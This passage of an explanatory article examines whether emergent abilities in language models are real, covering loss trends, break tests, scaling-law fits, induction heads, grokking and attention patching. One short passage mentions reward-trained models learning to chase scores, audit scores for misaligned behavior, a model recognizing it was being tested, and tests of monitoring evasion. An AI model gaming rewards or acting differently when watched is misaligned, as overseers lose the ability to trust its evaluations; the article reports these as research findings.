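Loss and capability indices can also show different trends over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of the evaluation organization METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. Two capability indices show no matching change, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which can raise benchmark scores with little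 change in loss.

Capability scores had sped up earlier, in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. The two companies may have scaled up reinforcement learning at different times. If so, both accelerations came from changes in how the models were trained, and neither loss nor calendar date alone would explain them.

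Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to evade. As 机器之心 explains, a developer could make the measured loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. To make the capability score look worse, however, the developer would have to release a worse product or lie about the results.

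A limit on pretraining might also push companies toward smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, average scores for misaligned behavior fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

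These objections are stronger against using loss as the only limit than against tracking it at all. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it stays informative after models score near the maximum on older benchmarks. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside capability scores for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

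Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish. Laws in California and New York use that level as the threshold for frontier AI. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in training methods, which lets newer models do far more with the same compute.

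### Replotting a jump on every axis

Replotting against a different measure of scale helps only if the models reached similar losses or compute budgets in different ways. Across the GPT-3 models, parameters and compute rise in exact proportion, so switching between those axes leaves the shape of the jump in arithmetic unchanged. A loss axis would only change the horizontal spacing between the same points.

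To tell whether a jump depends on parameters, compute or loss, researchers need models of several sizes, each trained on several amounts of text. They should measure every loss on the same validation text and convert it to bits per byte if the tokenizers differ. For current models, they should also test the base model separately from the finished one, and record how much reinforcement learning the finished model had and how many tokens it writes per answer.

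| Jump appears against | Rise is gradual against | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Compute and loss | Whether the larger models also trained on more text |
| Parameters and compute | Loss | Whether the data or the training method improved between models |
| Loss | Compute, including reinforcement learning | Later training, longer answers, a new tokenizer or validation text, or a loss close to its floor |
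| All of them | None | The scoring rule, gaps between models, and the training seed |

A jump that appears on only one axis suggests that the models also differ in something that axis doesn't measure. The ability may still be new and important, as it was in o3, but where the jump falls on that axis is a poor guide to when the next model family will gain it.

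## What can a statistical test for a break establish?

A test for a break can show that a particular smooth curve fits the scores worse than noise would explain, but not that the true curve is discontinuous or what caused it to change. With fewer than about ten models, as on many published scaling curves, the test often gives little evidence for or against a break.

### A score that ranks curves

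The developers of BIG-Bench measured how sudden a curve looks with a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues call the emergence score:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps).

A step is the change in score from one model size to the next. The sign is positive if the highest score comes at a larger size than the lowest. For scores of 25, 26, 25, 27 and 60 percent, the steps are 1, −1, 2 and 33, and their squares are 1, 1, 4 and 1,089. The median of the squares is 2.5, and its square root is about 1.58. Dividing the range of 35 by 1.58 gives an emergence score of about 22.

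| Scores, from smallest to largest model (percent) | Description | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | Even rise | 4 |
| 25, 26, 25, 27, 60 | Flat, then steep | 22 |
| 25, 26, 27, 60 | The same, without the third model | 35 |
| 25, 27, 60 | The same, without the second and third models | 1.5 |
| 25, 25.1, 25, 25.2, 60 | All five models, with a tenth of the variation in the flat part | 221 |

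Leaving out one model raises the emergence score from 22 to 35, and leaving out two lowers it to 1.5. The last row shows what could happen with about 100 times as many questions. The noise from the test would fall to a tenth, and the emergence score would rise tenfold, although the models had not changed.

The formula is useful for finding which of many curves deserve a closer look. But it has no cutoff that separates a real break from noise, and it doesn't compare the scores with a smooth curve. Its value also varies with the training seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which calls the measure breakthroughness, used it to pick out the most sudden-looking of 250 models trained on the same task with different seeds.

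### One line against two

Economists have long tested for breaks in series such as economic growth. The simplest test fits one straight line to all the data, then fits separate lines to the points before and after a chosen breakpoint. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce. For n points it uses

F = ((E₁ − E₂) / 2) / (E₂ / (n − 4)),

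where E₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line and E₂ is the sum around the two lines. The 2 counts the extra intercept and slope, and the 4 counts all the intercepts and slopes.

This works if researchers choose the breakpoint before seeing the data. If they try every breakpoint and keep the best one, noise is more likely to produce an apparent break, so the ordinary p-value is too small. The table shows how many times smaller E₂ must be than E₁ for significance at the 5 percent level, assuming independent, normally distributed noise of equal size. The last column divides the 5 percent by the number of possible breakpoints, which is slightly too strict because neighboring breakpoints give similar fits.

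| Models | Possible breakpoints | Ratio needed, breakpoint fixed in advance | Ratio needed, breakpoint found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 12 | 9 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 17 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Two separate lines and a breakpoint use five fitted numbers (two intercepts, two slopes and the breakpoint), so with five models no data are left over to test the fit. One line has only two points, so it fits them perfectly wherever they lie. The other has three, and the search chose the breakpoint that makes their errors smallest. The formula still produces a p-value because it doesn't count the breakpoint as a fitted number, but the ratios of 400 and 1,600 show that this p-value can establish little.

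### Corrections for the search

Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how the largest test statistic behaves in long series with no break. The ordinary theory fails because the breakpoint has no meaning unless a break exists. *Nonstationarity II*, a textbook chapter, gives an example with three coefficients and a search over the middle 70 percent of the data. The 5 percent cutoff for F in that example is 4.71, compared with about 2.6 for a breakpoint fixed in advance.

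Even the corrected cutoffs can be too low for short series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested about 50 years of quarterly US economic growth and got a test statistic of 27. The p-value depends on what the calculation allows for:

- If Hansen had fixed the date of the break in advance, the ordinary p-value would have been about 0.0003.
- Andrews's correction for the search gives 0.008.
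- Simulated series of the same length, with the same search, give 0.106, which is not significant.

This series had about 200 points, far more than most scaling curves.

A curve may also have several breaks. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews Bai and Perron's methods for this case. One method finds the set of breakpoints that minimizes the total squared error. Another tests "no break" against any number of breaks up to a limit such as five, with cutoffs that allow for the wider search. A third adds breaks one at a time and tests whether each addition improves the fit enough. Casini and Perron recommend starting with the second method because the third can stop too early. Its first step tests for a single break, which can miss a pair of changes that cancel out, as when a score dips and then recovers.

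Tests for a break usually exclude breakpoints near either end of the data, and Hansen recommends leaving out 15 percent at each end. But many reported jumps involve only the largest one or two models, which are at the end of the curve. PaLM's rise on Word in Context rests on a single model, and one point is not enough to fit a second line.

Noise also varies along the curve. On a 100-question test, sampling noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 points at a true score of 2 percent and 5 points at 50 percent. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that Andrews's cutoffs perform poorly when noise varies this way and simulated cutoffs do better.

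### A break test can detect a smooth curve

A significant result rules out only the curve that the researchers used for comparison. In the twelve-model example from the discussion of model sizes, the scores rise from 0 to 95 percent along a smooth S-curve with no noise. Against the logarithm of model size, one straight line leaves 27 times as much squared error as two lines do, far above the ratio of 3.7 needed for significance. The best breakpoint lies between 10 and 18 billion parameters, but the S-curve has no break. The test detected only that the scores don't lie on a straight line, which was obvious from the plot.

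*Nonstationarity II* likewise warns that, with economic data, the test also gives a significant result when a relationship changes slowly. For scaling curves, researchers should therefore compare the fit with a break to the best smooth curve they consider plausible. Sometimes they can straighten that curve first. The S-curve in this example becomes a straight line when the vertical axis shows log(score / (1 − score)), so a test for two lines on that axis would correctly find no break, provided the low scores are measured accurately and none is exactly zero.

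### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a family of curves that can bend. With one bend, the formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f).

x is the measure of scale and y is the error or score. The constant a is the value y approaches as x grows without limit, and b sets the starting level. If we plot y − a against x with logarithmic axes, the curve has two nearly straight parts joined by a bend near x = d. The first part has slope −c₀, and c₁ sets how much the slope changes at the bend. A smaller f makes the bend sharper.

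Caballero and colleagues call each bend a "break", but the curve is continuous for every f above zero, so a good fit with a broken scaling law is no evidence of a discontinuity. They acknowledge that the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough bends. They also count any curve with at least one break as emergent, which includes nearly every curve in their paper.

The formula was judged by its forecasts. On 15 of 20 language tasks, with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis, it predicted results at larger scales better than four simpler formulas did. The 20 tasks include 10 from BIG-Bench, and it was the best on 7 of those. This shows that allowing a bend often improves forecasts, though three of the four simpler formulas can't produce an S-shape at all.

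The small number of models is a limitation here too. A curve with one bend has six constants to fit, and GPT-3 came in eight sizes. Caballero and colleagues fitted the curve to the seven smaller models and accurately predicted the largest model's performance on some tasks. They report that on many other tasks, results vary so much between random seeds that a good forecast would need considerably more than seven points.

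Their experiment with four-digit addition shows how hard it is to forecast a bend that lies beyond the data. They trained small models on 144 to 1,008 examples, with more than 1,000 seeds for each plotted point. The curve steepened at about 415 examples, but they could forecast the rest only when they included models trained on at least 720. When they repeated the test with noise-free data generated from the fitted curve, the forecast still needed points up to about 415. So even with unlimited seeds, smaller training sets would have given almost no warning of this bend. If a later bend is sharp enough and far enough beyond the data, no current method can forecast what follows it.

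### Testing against simulated smooth curves

Most methods for fitting scaling laws give a single best curve, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes, so researchers have to find out separately how much the scores could vary around it. Hansen's approach to economic growth, simulating data with no break and repeating the whole search, works for scaling curves too:

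1. Before looking at the results, choose the score, the horizontal axis, the smooth formula and the range of possible breakpoints.
2. Fit the smooth formula to the real scores, then fit a version with a break. Record how much the break reduces the error.
3. Create at least 1,000 artificial sets of scores from the fitted smooth curve, with the same model sizes as the real data. For each model, first shift the true success rate at random to represent the seed, then draw right and wrong answers for the actual number of questions.
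4. Fit both formulas to every artificial set, using the same search for a breakpoint.
5. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of artificial sets where adding a break reduces the error at least as much as it did in the real data.

All the models usually answer the same questions, so each artificial dataset should also use one selection of questions for every model. Otherwise the simulation varies question difficulty separately for each model, when an unusually hard selection actually tends to lower all their scores together.

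The third step needs an estimate of how much scores vary between seeds, which a plot with one run per size can't provide. That estimate can decide the result. In the earlier example of five model sizes, where every run either learned the skill or failed, 57 percent of plots showed a clean step even though the chance of success rose evenly, so the p-value for a clean step would be 0.57. If researchers assumed that seeds shift scores by only a point or two, the same step would look highly significant.

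The result also depends on the choice of smooth formula. If the formula is too rigid, the p-value will be small even when the true curve has no break. Trying two or three reasonable formulas shows how much the choice matters. A formula flexible enough to become almost vertical will fit any jump, so no set of scores could count against it.

### The most striking curve out of 204

BIG-Bench has 204 tasks, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). If performance on every task improved smoothly, testing each one at the 5 percent level would still produce about 10 false breaks. Three model families would give 612 curves and about 31 false breaks. Scoring each task in several ways, or trying several prompts or horizontal axes, adds more chances of a false break.

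A simple correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. For 204 tasks, each p-value would have to be below about 0.00025, and measuring a p-value that small takes more than 4,000 simulated sets per task. Researchers can also simulate the selection by creating 204 smooth curves, keeping the most sudden-looking one, and repeating this many times. They can then check whether the most sudden-looking real curve stands out from the simulated ones they kept.

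Neither correction helps readers who see only the chosen plot and don't know how many others the researchers examined. A better check is to choose the task from one set of results and test for the break in another, such as new training runs with fresh questions. The breakpoint from the first set then serves as a prediction, so the researchers don't have to search for it again.

### When a test finds no break

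With few models, a statistical test will usually miss all but very large breaks. Suppose scores rise along a straight line across eight evenly spaced models, with an extra jump halfway. Each score has noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, roughly what a 200-question benchmark would produce for scores near 50 percent with 2 points of variation between seeds. The jump must be about 20 points for a test to detect it four times out of five, even if researchers know exactly where to look. If they have to search for the breakpoint, the jump must be larger still.

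A finding of "no significant break" on such a curve therefore doesn't mean that performance improved smoothly. Reporting the smallest jump the test would probably have detected is more informative. Researchers can estimate that size by repeating the simulation with jumps of different sizes added to the smooth curve and counting how often the test detects them.

### Breakpoints in training runs

Checkpoints can give dozens of points on one curve, enough to estimate where a change begins. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* tested 30 checkpoints from each model it trained. It measured how strongly an attention head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It then fitted connected straight lines to this score and defined emergence as the first point where two lines met.

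Such a fit locates a change on the assumption that one occurred. Better evidence that these breakpoints mean something comes from their regularity across runs. Three seeds gave similar breakpoints in each of six settings, and the formula

updates before emergence = e^13.26 / (batch size^0.37 × context size^0.62)

predicted them from the training setup. With a batch of 16 texts and a context of 1,024 tokens, for example, it gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986. Part of this is built in, because the number of tokens equals updates times batch size times context size, and the prediction also rises with both sizes. The checkpoints around 46 million tokens were 10 million apart, so the data can't show whether the change itself took 1 million tokens or 10 million.

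Different methods can also place the breakpoint in very different parts of the same run. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model on 100 million words and tracked 67 categories of grammar. For each category, they measured how much more probable the model found correct sentences than incorrect ones, and applied two methods to find when this gap changed:

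- The first, a version of a method called CUSUM, splits the checkpoints at every possible point and chooses the split with the largest difference between the average gap before and after.
- The second, from a software package called ruptures, looks for a split that makes the checkpoints on each side as similar to one another as possible. It can detect changes in the spread of the values as well as in their average.

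In nine categories, the model preferred the incorrect sentences early in its 30,800-step training run and the correct ones later. The first method put the change in these categories at step 20,367 on average, and the second put it at step 6,994. On one test about verbs such as "break", the estimates were steps 30,000 and 8,200.

The first method always returns a breakpoint, since some split must have the largest difference. If the gap grew along a straight line, every split would give the same difference, and the breakpoint would depend only on noise. Splits near the ends are especially sensitive to noise because one of the two averages comes from only a few checkpoints. In about a third of the categories where the model preferred the correct sentences both early and late, the method placed the breakpoint at step 350, close to the start of training. These results are too unstable to date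 the change precisely.

In *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection*, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) argue that no method works best for every kind of series. They run ten methods and keep the breakpoints that enough of them detect, for example at least five. Agreement makes a breakpoint's location more believable, but several methods may all report a break where the series only bends smoothly.

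### Has progress itself sped up?

Researchers also look for breaks in the progress of the best models over time. In the fits by Epoch AI and Anthropic mentioned at the start, capability grew faster after the breakpoint. In Anthropic's analysis, the later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which breakpoint was used.

Steady acceleration could produce a similar spread. Suppose capability grows with the square of time, with no break. Fitting separate lines to the two halves of the period gives a second slope three times the first. Moving the breakpoint to a quarter of the way through gives a ratio of 5, and moving it to three-quarters gives 2.3. A test for a break therefore needs to compare two straight lines with a smoothly accelerating curve. A real but gradual acceleration would still be important for safety, but it would give no reason to look for a particular event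 that caused it.

Capability records also violate the simplest tests' assumption that measurements are independent. Each new model builds on the methods of the previous one, so if one model lies above the trend, the next probably will too. Casini and Perron warn that break tests can find too many breaks when errors are strongly correlated in this way. The acceleration that people most want to detect is usually recent, and Hansen notes that the standard tests have little power near the end of a series.

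Even with decades of data, the date of a change can be unclear. Hansen's best estimate for the possible break in US growth was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90 percent interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011, which doesn't include the best estimate.

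## What evidence would justify positing a new mechanism?

The case for a new mechanism is strongest when researchers can make an ability appear early by supplying a particular internal computation, remove the ability by blocking that computation, and correctly predict when the ability will appear in new training runs. A jump on a scaling curve is much weaker evidence, and a mechanism can also form without causing a jump. Every ability depends on some computation inside the model, so positing a new mechanism means claiming that a larger or later model has a computation that a smaller or earlier one lacked.

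### Smooth curves from abrupt steps, and the reverse

The quantization model, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a mathematical version of the hypothesis, mentioned at the start, that many abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve. It assumes that a network learns the skills that are useful most often first. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, writes the drop in loss from the kth skill as proportional to

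k^(−(α+1)),

where α is a positive constant. After a network has learned n skills, the loss from the skills it still lacks is the sum of the remaining terms, or about n^(−α)/α. This is a power law, like the one that real loss curves follow. The table gives the figures for α = 1.

| Skills learned | Share of the learnable loss that remains | Share of that remainder removed by the next skill |
|---|---|---|
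| 10 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

A benchmark that tested only the 101st skill would jump from zero to a full score, while the remaining learnable loss fell by just 1 percent. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't rule out new mechanisms.

A smooth loss curve doesn't show that skills are discrete. In Brill's theory, a power law can arise in two ways. The data may split into many separate clusters, each needing its own function, which the network learns one after another. Or a single connected cluster may dominate the data, and the network approximates one continuous function ever more finely. Brill tested the theory only on toy data.

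Gradual changes can also produce a steep rise in a score, as the exact-match formula showed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many attention heads gradually developed the same kind of behavior. The heads' contributions added up, and overall performance rose sharply even though no single head changed suddenly.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds its last control loop, but the resulting leap in performance doesn't make the ability emergent. They also argue that behavior alone can't show that a network has entered a new phase. They ask for evidence that its internals have reorganized in a way that permits a shorter description, much as we can describe a fluid by its pressure and flow without tracking every molecule. For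 a language model, such a description would be a rule that predicts the model's behavior without reference to individual weights.

### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier, fit such a rule. Suppose a text mentions "Mary Smith" and later mentions "Mary" again. Two attention heads in different layers work together to predict "Smith":

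1. A previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Smith" now carries the information "after Mary".
2. When the model reaches the second "Mary", the induction head looks for a position with that record, finds "Smith" and raises its probability.

As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how much models gain from earlier context by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. This gain grew sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, when induction heads also formed. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

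Induction heads could form just as a model gets better at using earlier context by coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to build in what the previous-token head does. Models with one layer then learned to use earlier context, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models made the transition earlier in training. This is evidence that the formation of induction heads causes the improvement, whereas removing a head from a finished model would have shown only that this model relied on it.

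Measurements inside a model can also give early warning, but the lead may be small. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that the heads began attending to the right token slightly before the model's accuracy improved. Part of this lag comes from the scoring rule, because accuracy gives no credit when the right token climbs from 50,257th place to second. In the run the paper plots as an example, the right token's average rank improved at about the same time as the internal measures, so tracking the rank would have given nearly as much warning without looking inside the model.

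In the same experiments, induction heads did not form when the model saw 16 tokens or fewer at a time, or when the researchers cut the share of text passages with repeated word pairs to 30 percent. This is what one would expect if the heads form because copying repeated pairs lowers the loss.

### The circuit behind grokking

In grokking, a network's test accuracy rises long after it has learned its training examples. The network can start changing internally well before that rise. The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

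Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how trained networks solve the task. The network represents each number as an angle and adds angles using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb),

where a and b are the two numbers. The frequency w is a multiple of 2π/p for a clock with p hours. A candidate answer c then gets a score that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

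Because they knew the finished algorithm, they could define progress measures, which track how much of it is present in a network. They applied these measures to earlier checkpoints and found that the circuit had grown gradually while test accuracy was flat. Accuracy rose once the circuit was complete and the network had lost the parts that memorized training sums. The network did gain a new mechanism, but that mechanism had formed before the jump.

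Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one, under a training rule that penalizes large weights. The general circuit becomes more efficient than the memorizing one once there are enough training examples. The researchers predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if it was then trained on too few examples. Experiments confirmed this, which is the best support for this account.

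*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that nearly all evidence of internal changes preceding changes in behavior is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished mechanism first and then look for it in saved checkpoints. This method can't help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. Grokking experiments also differ from ordinary pretraining in the amount of data, the penalty on weights and the number of passes through the data, so their numerical results may not carry over.

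### Patching attention patterns in Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sudden abilities in models trained on ordinary text. They used the Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. They proceeded as follows:

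1. They chose a prompt with one right next token, such as a string followed by a copy of it that lacks the last token.
2. They checked whether each finished model gave the right token the highest probability.
3. If it did, they searched its checkpoints for the first one that also did.
4. They ran the prompt through that checkpoint and the one just before it. They then copied the attention pattern of one head at a time from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose.
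5. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effect and patched them together.

They studied four abilities: copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification. In the last task, the model must complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John and describes John giving something away. The correct completion names Mary as the recipient.

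Larger models gained the abilities earlier on average, and they gained them in more of their runs. In the runs shown in detail, the probability of the right token stayed low and then rose sharply between two neighboring checkpoints. Patching recovered most of the rise, and patching more heads had a larger effect. Copying required both a previous-token head and a head that attended to the token to be copied. On the sentence about Mary and John, one head attended mainly to "John" before the rise and mainly to "Mary" after it.

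The patch changes where a head attends but leaves the earlier checkpoint's other weights unchanged. Its success therefore shows that the earlier checkpoint already had much of what it needed and mainly lacked the right attention pattern.

#### A control with a known answer

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also trained small models on artificial tasks that have one. In one task, the model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s, and the model had to learn which three to use for each output.

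The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the model learned one output bit. During the drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads narrowed their focus to the relevant inputs. The loss fell smoothly and almost at once when the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores at the correct positions. When each output depended on eight inputs instead of three, models made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps without the bonus, but learned the task in under 1,000 steps with it.

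In another task, the color of each cell in a row depended on three neighboring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers supplied the attention pattern, the flat stretch lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

This control is good evidence that the search for an attention pattern can cause a plateau in loss followed by a sudden drop. But Baherwani and colleagues designed the tasks to make the pattern hard to find, so we can't tell from the results how often this happens in language.

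#### Limits of the Pythia evidence

The researchers selected heads by their effect on a prompt and then tested them together on the same prompt. Some heads may have ranked highly by luck, which would exaggerate the combined effect. Selecting the heads on one prompt and patching them on another would be a stricter test.

A comparison of different copying prompts partly addresses this. In seven runs of the largest model, an average of 6 of the top 16 heads for one prompt were also in the top 16 for another, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. In one run, however, the overlap was only 2.

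The patched attention pattern also comes from a model that has already solved the prompt, so a head that attends to "Mary" gives the earlier checkpoint part of the answer. The patch shows that the earlier model could use the name once the head attended to it, but not how the later model selects which name to attend to. Patching in a pattern from a sentence with the names in the opposite order would be one way to separate using the name from selecting it. If the head only directs attention, the earlier model should now output the wrong name.

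The rise may also be less abrupt than it looks. Different prompts for the same task started to work at different checkpoints, so an average over many prompts could climb gradually. Late checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, so a gradual change could happen between two of them. Probability is continuous, but it is not linear in the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the log-odds of the right token rise steadily from −2 to 2, its probability rises from 12 to 88 percent.

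The patching goes only from the later checkpoint to the earlier one. Putting the old attention patterns back into the later model would show whether it needs the new ones. Baherwani and colleagues note that their models all have fewer than 1 billion parameters and that the abilities they tested are elementary, so the findings may not extend to complex skills in larger models.

### Explanations that need no new mechanism

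A jump in score may come from an existing ability. Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that many supposedly emergent abilities are uses of in-context learning, or learning from examples in the prompt. As Krakauer and colleagues summarize it, larger models get predictably better at this, and instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) adds to the effect.

If in-context learning explains the jump, the arithmetic test with two worked examples measures both how well GPT-3 adds and how well it learns from its prompt. The jump should then shrink or vanish when researchers remove the worked examples and use a model without instruction tuning. If the jump remained, in-context learning could not fully explain it for that task.

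Even if an explanation of this kind successfully replaces many task-specific mechanisms with one general ability, that ability may itself depend on a mechanism that forms abruptly, as induction heads do.

Another possibility is that smaller models have a latent ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested whether fine-tuning reveals it. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical. They described each score as a flat line that starts to climb at a threshold,

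score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the climb begins, A is the slope and B is the flat level. The more fine-tuning data they used, the further the threshold moved toward weaker models. They fitted this shift with

E(D) = k × (log D)^b + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, b and C are constants. To predict when an ability would appear from a prompt alone, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

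As an invented example, suppose the threshold loss with D examples is E(D) = 1.9 + 0.04 × ln D. The threshold is then 2.27 with 10,000 examples, 2.13 with 300, and 1.96 with the 5 examples in a prompt. Someone whose best model had only reached a loss of 2.1 could observe the first two thresholds and use them to estimate the third.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and checked it against the larger models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within a loss of 0.1 of the observed one. They could predict ahead by up to 4.3 times the compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K figure is less secure, because one forecast narrowly missed even though it was made from more compute than the earliest successful one.

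These results show that the point where an ability appears depends partly on how researchers elicit it. If a few hundred training examples are enough to make a 3-billion-parameter model succeed at a task, it is premature to claim that the model lacks the mechanism for it. Latent ability can explain why the threshold moved, but the fine-tuned models still had a flat stretch and a threshold, which latent ability does not explain.

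Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning uncovers an existing ability or speeds up an internal change. Researchers could find out by searching the weaker model for the relevant circuit before fine-tuning. If the circuit is already there, fine-tuning only puts it to use, but if it appears only during fine-tuning, the weaker model lacked it.

### The physicist's standard for a phase transition

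Physicists don't accept a steep curve in a single system as proof of a phase transition. They compare systems of increasing size and check whether the change gets sharper in a predictable way. For this they need three quantities:

- a control parameter, such as temperature, which they vary
- an order parameter, such as magnetization, which measures how organized the system is
- the size of the system

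In a continuous phase transition, the range over which the change happens shrinks in proportion to (system size)^(−1/ν), where ν is a constant. If ν is 1, a system ten times larger changes over a range one-tenth as wide. In a smooth crossover, the range stops shrinking once the system is large enough.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this standard to modular addition. The control parameter was the share of all possible sums that the network trained on. The size was p, the number of hours on the clock, which they limited to prime numbers. For the order parameter, they measured how strongly the network's internal states varied along their five main directions compared with all the others. A high value means that a few directions dominate, as one would expect once the network has organized the numbers into a regular structure. They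 trained 50 seeds at each setting and ran three tests:

1. The change in the order parameter should get sharper as p grows. It did across all 13 primes, from 53 to 251.
2. A statistic that describes the distribution of results across seeds should give curves that cross at the same training share for every p. The curves crossed near 39 percent in the first experiment and near 42 percent in a more detailed one with primes up to 397. In the detailed experiment, the crossings were only a third as spread out.
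3. The peak variation between seeds should keep growing with p, not level off. A power law fitted the peaks better than a curve that levels off. If each prime contributes one peak, the reported figures imply that the leveling curve left 2.4 times as much squared error in the first experiment and 16 times as much in the second.

This is much better evidence than a steep curve, because any of the tests could have failed. But the largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and the leveling curve was a weak comparison, since its formula can never grow faster than in proportion to p. If the peaks grew faster than that at first and leveled off later, the power law would still fit better over this range. Bi and colleagues describe the leveling curve as a simple alternative, not the only possible one. They also couldn't tell whether the transition is discontinuous. One statistic suggested that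 it is for the largest primes, but the runs did not split into two clusters.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) estimates ν and other constants for grokking from training runs and compares them with values from theory. The theoretical values satisfy the expected relations to one another by construction, so only the comparison with measured values tests the theory.

This standard is hard to apply to the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic because model size is already the horizontal axis, so another variable would have to represent system size. Krakauer and colleagues add that scale is not a simple control parameter like temperature, because it combines many interdependent weights and a large body of text.

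#### Testing a claimed transition in a small transformer

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes training a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. It reports a transition between epochs 230 and 250 of 600. Around that time, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell.

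Hong and Hong mainly measured the index of dispersion. They split the model's output into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window, and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. An index of 1 matches a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare independent events follow. The index for correct words started near 1 and ended below it, while the index for incorrect words did the reverse. They interpret this flip as an internal reorganization.

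But steady improvement would also produce the flip. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The number of correct words in a window has a mean of 21q and a variance of 21q(1 − q), so its index, the variance divided by the mean, is 1 − q. The index for incorrect words is q. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the index for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the index for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The two indices are also not independent evidence, because the correct and incorrect words in every window add up to 21.

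This calculation doesn't explain why the index for correct words briefly returned toward 1 during the reported transition. A temporary drop in spelling accuracy could cause that, and so could a tendency for correct words to come in bursts. The model may well have changed quickly at that point. But Hong and Hong tested only one model size, so they couldn't check whether the change sharpens as the model grows, and they measured only the model's output. They leave comparing sizes and looking for internal changes to future work.

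### Five kinds of evidence

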